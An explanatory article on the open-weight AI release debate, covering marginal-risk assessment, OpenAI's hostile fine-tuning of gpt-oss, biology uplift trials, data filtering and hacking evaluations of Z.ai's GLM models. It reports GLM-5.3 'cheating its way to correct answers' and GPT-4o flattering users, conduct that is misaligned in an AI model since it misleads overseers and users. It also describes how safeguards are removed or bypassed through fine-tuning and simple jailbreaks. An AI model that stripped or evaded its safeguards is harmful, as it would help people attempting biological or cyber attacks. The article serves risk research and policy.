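# The debate over releasing frontier AI model weights

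## What releasing a model's weights means, and how the added risk is judged

An AI model such as the one behind ChatGPT is stored mostly as a very long list of numbers, called weights. During training, the developer runs text, images or other data through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its outputs. The finished weights determine how the model turns a question into an answer. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model.

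An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, such as Meta's Llama models or those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Outsiders can use a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, only through a service that its developer controls, such as a website or an API, which lets other companies' programs send requests to the model. People often call open-weight models "open source", but this is usually wrong because most developers withhold the training data and code, and some attach conditions to the licence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence guided by more than 100 experts, lists seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use to models published with weights, data and code and no limits on use. The debate is about the point on that scale at which the weights become public, because releasing them brings many of the risks.

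A frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest general capability of its time, costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but copying its weights costs almost nothing. Llama 3.1 405B, a leading open-weight model of 2024, fits on a USB stick, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

Anyone who has the weights can also change the model, usually by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new data. This normally costs a small fraction of what the original training cost. Speakers of a minority language can fine-tune a model to write better in their language, and a hospital can fine-tune one to draft medical notes. Fine-tuning can also train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests.

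### What a developer gives up

The developer of a closed model can try to stop misuse by training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering what users send and what the model returns, watching accounts for signs of abuse, and banning the people responsible. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains that very little of this protection remains once the weights are public.

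A downloaded model runs on the user's own or rented machines, where the developer does not see the requests. The developer has no accounts to ban and no customers whose identity it could check. A licence can forbid harmful uses, but somebody planning a crime can ignore it. Users can also leave off any filters that the developer publishes with the weights.

The remaining safeguard is the model's trained refusals, which are part of the weights. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so designers can at most hope to increase the amount needed. In late 2025 that amount was still small. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk from that time, Stephen Casper said that the best protections added after a model's main training withstood a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning, perhaps a couple of hundred. Leaving hazardous biology out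 of the training data worked about ten times better in an experiment he took part in. He also suggested searching Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, for the words "uncensored" and "abliterated". The search turned up some 7,000 models that users had deliberately fine-tuned to remove safeguards.

After releasing a model's weights, the developer also can no longer repair or withdraw every copy. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the old version. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released that August. People were downloading that model from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install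 it. A hosting site can remove the model, but this hinders casual users much more than determined ones.

A developer can release a closed model's weights later, but it can't take back weights it has already released. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) make this asymmetry central to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, the guidelines they wrote for Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and the developer Z.ai. They add that the largest open-weight models need a lot of hardware and expertise to run and fine-tune, which keeps most individuals from modifying them. But one capable team can strip out the safeguards and publish the result for everyone else to download.

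### The case for release, the case against, and how the dispute began

Supporters of release argue that it spreads control over an important technology beyond a handful of companies and lets people keep sensitive data on their own machines. Researchers need the weights for much of the work that makes AI safer, such as tracing how a model reaches its answers. Having the weights also lets them repeat an experiment years later, even if the developer has retired the model.

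Opponents argue that a model able to help a biologist or a security engineer can also help someone build a weapon or break into a hospital's network. The developer of a closed model can at least notice misuse and respond, but if an open model turns out to be more dangerous than expected, the developer can't recall the copies people have already downloaded.

The debate goes back to February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a family of four language models. Because it feared mass-produced disinformation, OpenAI released the models over nine months, from smallest to largest, and found no evidence of misuse in that time. In March 2023 Meta offered the first LLaMA models to researchers who accepted a non-commercial licence. The weights leaked almost immediately, and two US senators wrote to Mark Zuckerberg to complain. The best models stayed closed throughout this period. In January 2025 DeepSeek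 published R1, which matched OpenAI's o1 on a number of benchmarks, and strong open-weight models began to appear every few weeks.

### Marginal risk in six steps

Hardly anyone disputes that criminals can misuse an open-weight model, but they can also misuse a search engine. It is harder to establish the marginal risk, which is how much a release adds to what criminals could already do. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard way of assessing it. Its 25 authors included people at Meta, EleutherAI and Hugging Face, which publish or host open models, as well as academics with no such stake.

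Kapoor and colleagues begin with five properties that distinguish open models. Users get broader access, more freedom to customise the model, and the ability to adapt and run it on their own hardware. Developers can no longer withdraw the model, or monitor and moderate its use. A little oversight remains possible, because companies that specialise in hosting models know which ones they run and could cooperate with the developer. These properties hold for every open model and every kind of misuse, so they aren't enough to judge how dangerous a particular release is. To judge that, Kapoor and colleagues use six steps based on threat modelling in computer security. One of their examples is the use of AI to find exploitable flaws in software.

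1. Identify the threat: the misuse, how it would happen, and who would attempt it with what resources. Here the threat is automated searching for software vulnerabilities, by anyone from a lone hacker to a state-sponsored group.
2. Establish the existing risk, without open models. Attackers already have an advantage, because they need one flaw while defenders must deal with all of them. They also have tools. "Fuzzers", which feed a program unexpected inputs until something breaks, have existed for decades, and Metasploit, a kit for testing break-ins, is free.
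3. Establish the existing defences. Defenders layer their protections so that one flaw does not open the whole system. They run the same search tools first and patch what they find, and many firms pay outsiders who report bugs.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. The authors knew of no case in which criminals had successfully automated the search with an open model. Sellers on the dark web advertised such tools, but it was unclear whether these relied on open models. Nor would a closed model obviously have been safer, because honest programmers also ask for flaws in code and a monitor struggles to tell the two apart. Given the code from a recent vulnerability, ChatGPT and the open-weight Llama 2 both spotted the problem.
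5. Judge how easily society could defend against the new risk. Google had already used language models to extend the reach of its fuzzing tool, and defenders have better access to their own systems than attackers do.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The analysis assumes that defenders will keep better access to the best tools, that they will invest in using them, and that the balance between attack and defence will not shift dramatically as models improve.

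The verdict that the marginal risk was low applied to early 2024, and step six shows where it could go out of date. In April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had seen since it began testing. Those jumps cast doubt on the last assumption. The assumption about access holds as long as open models trail closed ones, so the size of that lag matters a great deal in the later disputes.

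Kapoor and colleagues applied the same steps to sexual images of real people made without their consent and reached a very different result, judging the marginal risk considerable. People were already making such images with Photoshop, and a Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000. But users could fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, run it on a laptop, and share it with people who had no skill. Several incidents had already done real harm. Defences looked weak because released models could not be recalled.

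They then picked one earlier study for each of seven kinds of misuse and marked how fully it dealt with each step. Six of the seven were incomplete. The exception was a 2023 study of computer-generated child sexual abuse material, which estimated that such material made up less than 1% of what circulated on the forums it studied and traced most of it to the open Stable Diffusion models. Four studies, on phishing, malware, disinformation and bioweapons, offered no evidence for step four. The bioweapons study, for instance, examined whether untrained people could obtain a pandemic virus with a model's help, but not how far they would have got with the internet alone.

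Kapoor and colleagues stressed that a low mark did not mean a study was wrong. A study did not have to compare open models with anything to be in the sample. A lack of evidence of added risk is also not evidence that the added risk is small. Kapoor and colleagues also said that their framework is not enough on its own to decide whether to release a model. It does not weigh benefits against risks or account for the downsides of withholding a model, and it does not cover dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

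### Added to what?

The *International AI Safety Report* described broad agreement by January 2025 that marginal risk was the right measure. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration had used it in 2024 to advise on whether to restrict release, and OpenAI used it later in 2025 to justify publishing gpt-oss. But marginal risk is the risk with release minus a baseline risk, so the result depends on which baseline is chosen.

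Some invented numbers make this plain. Suppose that novices who attempt a certain harmful task succeed 9 times in 100 with the help of a new open-weight model. The uplift, or improvement in their ability, could be any of these:

| What the novices would otherwise use | Successes per 100 attempts (invented) | Added by the new model |
|---|---|---|
| The web alone | 2 | 7 |
| A closed model with its safeguards on | 3 | 6 |
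| The best open-weight model already available | 8 | 1 |

A critic of the release can report a seven-point rise while the model's developer reports a one-point rise, without either making a mistake.

Each baseline has a weakness. The web was a natural choice in 2023, when participants with internet access but no AI found bioweapon-related information about as often as participants who also had a chatbot. That result goes out of date quickly because it concerns the chatbots of 2023. Comparing a release with a guarded closed model makes the closed model look safer than it is if one assumes that its safeguards work. Attackers still get past such safeguards at a high rate, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Comparison with other open models makes almost any release look harmless if someone else has recently released a similar model.

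The reply to this objection is that the baseline should depend on the decision being made. A single developer cannot remove its rivals' models from the internet, so it can reasonably treat them as already available. A government rule for all developers would affect those rivals too, so the fair comparison is with the world the rule would produce, including whatever foreign developers kept publishing. Kapoor and colleagues allow several baselines, even hypothetical ones. The objection therefore weakens a bare claim that a release has "low marginal risk" much more than it weakens an analysis that names its baseline and explains the choice.

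### Small steps that add up

The other objection, which is harder to answer, is that small increases in risk add up. Suppose the new model in the example is the seventh in a series of open-weight models. The first raised the novices' success rate from 2 in 100 to 3, the second raised it to 4, and so on up to 9. Each developer compared its model with the best one already available and truthfully reported an increase of one point. If novices make 1,000 attempts a year, the seven releases together raised the number of successes from 20 to 90, even though no single decision looked reckless.

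The *International AI Safety Report* compares this gradual rise in risk to a frog in slowly heating water. It proposes setting a tolerable level of risk beforehand and checking every release against it. This means judging the absolute risk, which is the total once the model is available, as well as the marginal risk. A ceiling of 5 in 100 would have allowed the first three releases and ruled out the fourth.

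A ceiling also has drawbacks. It stops only the fourth developer, whose release adds no more danger than the first did. And if the authorities set the ceiling only after six releases, blocking the seventh leaves the rate at 8, because the earlier models remain in circulation. Measuring absolute risk can establish that the situation has become intolerable, but not that blocking one more release would improve it much. A ceiling limits the risk only if it is set early and applied to every developer.

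The total need not rise with every release, either, because defences improve in the meantime. Companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences, and software firms can patch vulnerabilities. If defenders in the example had taken one point off the rate between each release and the next, it would never have passed 3. The lag between closed and open models is therefore useful, since defenders can use the best closed systems to prepare before similar abilities become available without safeguards. Tse and colleagues accept that small increases can compound, and recommend that developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend has moved the threshold for release, but they do not give a figure for that threshold.

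### Whether evaluations use a baseline

Most did not in January 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report*. Tse and colleagues repeat the complaint in November 2026, but their evidence is the same report, so this is little evidence about the 22 months in between.

Some evaluations from those months make the comparison. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's gpt-oss against rival open models and a closed model with its refusals removed. They fine-tuned their own model for harm, but not the rivals. In July 2026 AISI published its first analysis of how far the leading open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking.

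Both compare what models can do, which is only part of step four. Testing a model cannot settle how many people would attempt the harm or how well existing defences would hold. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, 22 researchers, several of them from AISI, write that it is still unclear how much risk open-weight models will add compared with closed ones.

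## OpenAI's gpt-oss, 2025: testing a model after hostile fine-tuning

In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. In July it had postponed the release to do more safety testing, according to *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, an opinion article by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel.

Developers of earlier open-weight models had usually reported how often the model refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues, the OpenAI team behind the new tests, thought this measured the wrong thing, because an attacker can change the model before using it. One of their tests consists of long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, on which human experts score about 20%. The released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. After the team trained away the refusals and gave the model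 more training in biology, it scored higher than the experts.

### How OpenAI attacked its own model

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who had technical skill and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but who could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. They then took on that role and fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b. First they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none of them. Its general ability, measured on graduate-level science questions, stayed about the same.

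OpenAI's researchers then used reinforcement learning to train the model separately for biology and hacking. In this method, the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. For biology, they used question sets about laboratory work and taught the model to use a web browser better. For hacking, they used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.

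The threshold came from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal rules on dangerous abilities. A model counts as "High" in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, beyond what they could get elsewhere. OpenAI had judged its closed model o3 to be below High in both biology and hacking, so the team used o3 as the point of comparison. If the altered gpt-oss did no better than o3, it was presumably below High too. For biology, the team used a version of o3 without refusals. It also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

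### The scores

In biology, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on a test of tacit knowledge (know-how that is seldom written down) but scored below o3 on OpenAI's other tests. It matched Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge and slightly beat DeepSeek R1 at finding errors in lab protocols. On the long questions about biological threats, it differed from the three open models by no more than the margin of error. It clearly beat them on one test, built from protocols that experts had used in the lab and that nobody could find online.

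OpenAI also ran four tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on the risks of biotechnology. On average, the altered model performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a web browser. Human experts still did better at debugging protocols.

The extra training made little difference to gpt-oss's hacking ability. The model had never refused the hacking tests, and the browser seldom helped. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as stopping too soon or wasting time on slow commands. No version of the model beat o3. In simulated networks, where an attack takes a sequence of steps, every model scored zero unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve three quarters of them.

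"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available, but that the marginal risk was small. This finding helped OpenAI decide to release the weights.

The team named several weaknesses in its tests. It did not fine-tune the rival open models for harm, so it underestimated what an attacker could get from them and probably overstated how much gpt-oss added. But the training sets were also small, the tools were simple, and the hacking exercises included no newly discovered flaws in real software. Nor did the team try putting back the hazardous biology that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. A better-prepared attacker might therefore get more out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did. The finding that gpt-oss added little to existing open models is better supported than the finding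 that it stayed below High.

Most of the tests were also harmless stand-ins for parts of a real attack, and some margins of error were several points wide. Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of small steps could still take open models past the threshold.

Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI set the threshold, judged the results and made the decision with no outside oversight. Outsiders ran tests and commented, but they had no say over the release. Even so, few other developers did as much. DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable tests. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, published in March 2026, says there was no other known frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported hostile fine-tuning before release.

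### Do novices do better with a model's help?

The High threshold concerns what novices could do with a model, which a test of the model alone can't measure. Two studies published in February 2026 had people work with closed models from 2025.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 biology novices difficult problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those who could use AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests for which expert scores existed, they beat experts who had worked without AI. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting past the models' safeguards to obtain sensitive information. However, the study was small, with ten people doing all the written tests. Everyone knew whether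 they were in the group with AI, and the study included no laboratory work.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, studied the question in a laboratory with 153 people who had little lab experience, most of them undergraduates. Participants had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was one that laboratories use to carry genes into cells. All participants could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen for dangerous content. Participants received safety training and a lesson in using AI models, but no protocols, and had to work out which materials they needed.

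Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could have detected only a very large effect on completion. There were some signs of a smaller effect. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

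Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could be zero, but it was probably well below the fourfold gain that Zhang and colleagues found for tasks done at a computer.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found that the difference was only partly explained by the need for practical lab skill, which a chatbot can't supply. With colleagues at SecureBio and the research institute RAND, they reviewed the participants' chats and lab notebooks for a task that began with choosing the right pieces of DNA. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces. Only 12 of them completed the task, so the bench work looked like the main obstacle.

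But many of the 56 had also requested wrong pieces and then used them. Only 29 people used pieces and a method that could have worked, so the success rate at the bench may be as high as 41%, rather than the 21% originally counted. Bad advice from the models caused many of the failures. Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, and that a new trial could find more uplift. That prediction is reasonable, but testing it would take another trial. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), also written for SecureBio, argues that inexperience is a weak defence anyway, because the simplest route to misuse requires only basic lab skills.

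Neither study used gpt-oss or any model fine-tuned for harm. The lab tasks also left out later stages of an attack, such as producing an agent in quantity and releasing it, and the participants were novices, so the results are weak evidence about people with some training. The lab trial is still mildly reassuring about the decision to release gpt-oss in August 2025, because the altered gpt-oss was about as good at biology as o3, and the best closed models of that summer gave novices at most a modest advantage in the lab. It is much less reassuring about the stronger open-weight models of 2026.

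### How easily refusals come off

Users have since published hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the refusals removed, according to Özcan and colleagues. Developers of stronger protections often report that their methods withstand thousands or tens of thousands of hostile training examples. *Open Technical Problems* notes that when other researchers attack these protections, even the best fail within several hundred steps of fine-tuning. A step is one adjustment of the weights after a batch of examples. Protections that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

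Some of these methods go beyond refusals and try to make a finished model forget a subject, which researchers call unlearning. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined models that had supposedly unlearned hazardous cybersecurity knowledge and found that most of the methods they tested seem to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. That would explain why a little fine-tuning can bring it back.

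### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Removing knowledge from a finished model is hard, so a developer can instead try to keep the model from learning it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove hazardous biology. The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the main training data. A milder version passed some of the suspect documents to a small AI classifier, which kept the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. The models trained on filtered data did much worse than the others on questions about hazardous biology, and about as well on everything else.

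The models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words). Harmless fine-tuning did not restore the missing knowledge either, though training on ordinary encyclopaedia text undid one of the leading rival methods.

The filtered models could still use the missing information when a user supplied it in a passage. Another protection, added after training, helped against this, but nothing the team tried withstood an attack that combined such passages with fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can find the right passage may not need the model much. But *Open Technical Problems* suggests that a model that knows the subject might search the web better than one that doesn't, just as human experts search better than novices. It reports no known direct test of this in large models.

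Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning can also be inexpensive. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) calculated in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one of O'Brien and colleagues' fine-tuning runs would cost about $50 in rented computing time. The attacker would still need a suitable set of texts and the skill to use it.

Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at AISI, ran an experiment on protein language models, which learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins and whose developers typically release the weights. The team removed virus proteins from the training data and found that the resulting models were worse at predicting how mutations affect virus proteins but performed almost as well on other proteins. The effect was stronger in larger models. But fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost ability, and it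 cost no more than about $80 even for the largest model, which had 3 billion weights.

The cost rose with model size, so it would presumably be higher for a frontier model. Even if it were a thousand times higher, at $80,000, it would be less than a tenth of the budget OpenAI assumed for its attacker. Filtering can deter a casual user, but a well-funded group with the right data could get past it.

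OpenAI had also filtered the training data of gpt-oss, roughly halving the amount of some biology material. Wallace and colleagues found no benefit from the filtering. Gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose developers had not cut biology data in the same way. The contrast with *Deep Ignorance* suggests that a filter has to be strict to work, but this is hard to be sure of because developers rarely publish how much they removed or how.

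### Putting dangerous knowledge in removable parts

A strict filter also takes knowledge away from vaccine researchers, and a developer who wants to serve them has to train a second model. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), from the company AE Studio in collaboration with Anthropic, describes a method called GRAM that avoids the second training run. GRAM adds a small block of extra weights to each layer for every sensitive subject. When the training text is about virology, the virology blocks always learn from it, while the shared weights learn from only some of it (about half in the main experiment). Most of the specialised knowledge therefore collects in the blocks, which the developer can delete before publishing the weights. With four sensitive subjects, one training run yields 16 possible versions of the model.

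In models of up to 5 billion weights, deleting a block worked about as well as filtering, and it worked better when the training data was incompletely labelled. With only half the text labelled, the filtered models were as good at the forbidden subjects as an ordinary model after 85% of its training. The GRAM models matched an ordinary model after 60% of its training, so they still learned a good deal about those subjects.

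Roland and colleagues tested tamper resistance much more lightly than *Deep Ignorance* did, fine-tuning their models on about half a million tokens, some 600 times fewer. GRAM held up about as well as filtering, and an unlearning method mostly failed. The team expects that an attacker with much more data could recover part of the missing ability. They measured success by how well a model predicts the next token, which may not match how much the model helps with a real task.

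Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls the results preliminary. The company has not used GRAM in any of its production models and isn't sure it ever will. The paper also warns that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with useful ones for either filtering or GRAM to separate. Hacking is the most likely case, since defenders need to find the same flaws as attackers.

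### Does safety research need public weights?

Supporters of release say that open weights help researchers make AI safer, and some of the work above depended on them. Shone and Dunlap had to read the activity of individual neurons inside a model, which an ordinary API does not reveal. Although they did the work through an Anthropic fellowship programme, they used open-weight models. *Open Technical Problems* credits the release of DeepSeek R1 with allowing independent safety research on a model close to the frontier. Outside researchers have also repeatedly shown that protections fail under fine-tuning, which required models they could alter.

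Much of this research did not need a frontier model, though. The researchers trained their own small models for *Deep Ignorance*, GRAM and the protein study, and could have done so even if every frontier model had stayed closed. Roland and colleagues don't know whether their results hold at frontier scale, but publishing the weights of today's frontier models would not settle that, because a developer has to build GRAM in during training. Public weights would help more once a developer had trained a large model with GRAM, because outsiders could then test it by attacking it.

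Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, disputed the supporters' argument in a July 2026 statement on the company's website. He did not accept that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, and thought they were at least as likely to make this harder. But he named GRAM as a possible way to make open-weight models safer.

A developer can also give vetted researchers access without releasing a model to everyone. In April 2026, SecureBio had access for a week to two unreleased versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the biology filters switched off, and found that they outscored human experts on its tests of biological knowledge. This kind of access is enough to measure what a model can do. To study how well safeguards withstand tampering, researchers also need to fine-tune the model, which a developer can allow on its own servers. Tracing how a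 model stores knowledge generally requires the weights themselves or equally deep access from the developer.

Özcan and colleagues suggest that developers might in future give some weights only to verified users for approved purposes. That would make more of this research possible, but somebody would have to decide who qualifies, and a developer might be reluctant to give its critics access. The weights could also leak, as those of the first LLaMA models did.

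## GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, 2026: open models near the frontier in hacking

OpenAI tried to train gpt-oss to be better at hacking in 2025 but made little progress. A year later, open-weight models were much better at it. Two of the strongest came from Z.ai, which researchers from Tsinghua University in Beijing founded in 2019 as Zhipu AI. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 and published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August.

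### How far GLM-5.2 trailed closed models

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, estimates the gap. AISI gave the models 70 narrow tasks in skills such as finding flaws in software, attacking websites and breaking codes. The easiest required a technical background but little knowledge of security, and the hardest usually required at least ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI had released four months earlier.

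AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps in sequence, and AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled.

Based on these results, AISI estimated the capability lag, the time an open-weight model takes to match a closed one, at 4 to 7 months. It had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The 7-month figure is less certain because AISI had few simulated networks to test on. A model can also stall because it loses track of a long plan, even if it has the hacking skill for the next step. The networks had no defenders watching for intruders, so a real attack would be harder.

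GLM-5.2 was also cheaper to use. At the developers' advertised prices, one full-length run on the network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with either Opus model. On narrow tasks that GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 both solved every time, the cost per task was $6.12 and $15.17 respectively. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open-weight model, did not get as far on the network, but it cost only $1.19 per run, so an attacker could buy about 70 runs for the price of one with Opus.

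The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests models, reached a similar estimate of GLM-5.2's ability. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the testers put models on a common scale using item response theory, a method from exam statistics. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model solves the task with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

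CAISI estimated these scores from the test results, using a scale on which 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. A 400-point gain would raise a model's chance of completing a task from 50% to about 91%, or odds of 10 to 1. GLM-5.2 scored close to Opus 4.6 in hacking and close to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months old, in general ability.

The strongest closed models were still well ahead. CAISI tested models on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a flawed copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, then tries to write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. It scores points for each of 16 abilities the exploit demonstrates, up to running any code the attacker chooses. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, Opus 4.8 scored 38% and Mythos Preview scored 57%.

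*Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), by the security company Irregular, also found the model weakest at long attacks. GLM-5.2 showed technical depth comparable to that of closed models on limited tasks but completed none of Irregular's multistage attack scenarios.

### Why the lag understates the difference in risk

CAISI also tested which requests GLM-5.2 would refuse. The model refused most of 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose, but none of ten exploit-building tasks that did not. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but much more often and in more detail than the US models. CAISI did not check whether the biology answers were correct. It treated all these results as a minimum for how much the model would help, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the refusals.

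To compare the models' abilities, CAISI tested Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their safeguards switched off. The public versions have those safeguards on, so CAISI was comparing GLM-5.2, as anyone could download it, with versions of the closed models that ordinary customers could not get.

Suppose a closed model appears in February and an equally capable open-weight model appears in June. A programmer who needs help with harmless code has waited four months for an open version, but a criminal blocked by the closed model's filters gets access to that capability for the first time in June. The open release therefore adds more risk than a comparison of test scores would suggest. How much more depends on how often attackers get past the filters.

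Privacy may matter to criminals as much as a model's ability. Saxe argued in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single task holds back most of the criminal hacking economy, but that private AI agents could help with many tasks at once. One person could direct a team of agents through the stages of a break-in without a company monitoring them. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that security researchers were similarly concerned about how cheap and accessible such help was becoming.

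### Z.ai holds back GLM-5.3 for two weeks

On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but did not publish the weights. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, the company said the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that the company would spend two weeks testing and strengthening the safety controls. Until then, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments.

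The journalists Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai also said it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. But Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified the model once the weights were public.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, contrasts this temporary restriction with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. Z.ai ended its restriction on 28 August by putting the weights on Hugging Face. *GLM-5.3* (2026), an article on the German technology site KIberblick, calls the delay notable for a company that usually releases quickly, but says outsiders cannot judge what the two weeks achieved.

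The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash came out under the MIT licence, which imposes almost no conditions, but the full GLM-5.3 has its own licence. According to KIberblick, that licence is close to MIT but requires companies that sell access to hosted models and have more than $10 billion in annual revenue to pass a security review by Z.ai before using the model commercially. This gives Z.ai some influence over the largest cloud companies but none over criminals who have their own copies.

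### What Z.ai's own tests found

Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2. In the model card, *GLM-5.3*, the company attributes every improvement to later training and says hacking ability developed faster than it had expected. Axios reported, though, that Z.ai had let the model practise hacking tasks to get better at finding vulnerabilities.

The shared base model also matters for judging GLM-5.2. When AISI and CAISI tested GLM-5.2 in the summer, Z.ai was weeks away from announcing a version that scored more than twice as high at building exploits. A well-funded attacker with the GLM-5.2 weights might have achieved some of the same gain, although few could match Z.ai's resources. OpenAI had imitated this kind of attacker when it tested gpt-oss.

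On CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities in software, Z.ai reported scores of 84.5% for GLM-5.3, 83.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5 and 83.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The closed models did much better at turning flaws into attacks. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 78.0% for Fable 5 and 76.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On another set of 869 exploit-building tasks, each with a six-hour limit, GLM-5.3 completed 130, Fable 5 completed 247 and GPT-5.6 Sol completed 293.

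### What outsiders found

In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model in hacking. On 29 September, Anthropic published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which described GLM-5.3 as strong, like Mythos Preview, at building complete exploits without human help. In simulated tests, Anthropic's researchers got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts, using simple techniques that failed against Claude models with safeguards on.

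Anthropic sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's, so it benefits from a comparison in which its own product withstands every attack. The finding that GLM-5.3's refusals are weak is still believable, because testers with no model to sell also met few refusals. In October, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 refused none of the 13 multistage attack scenarios on which Irregular tested it.

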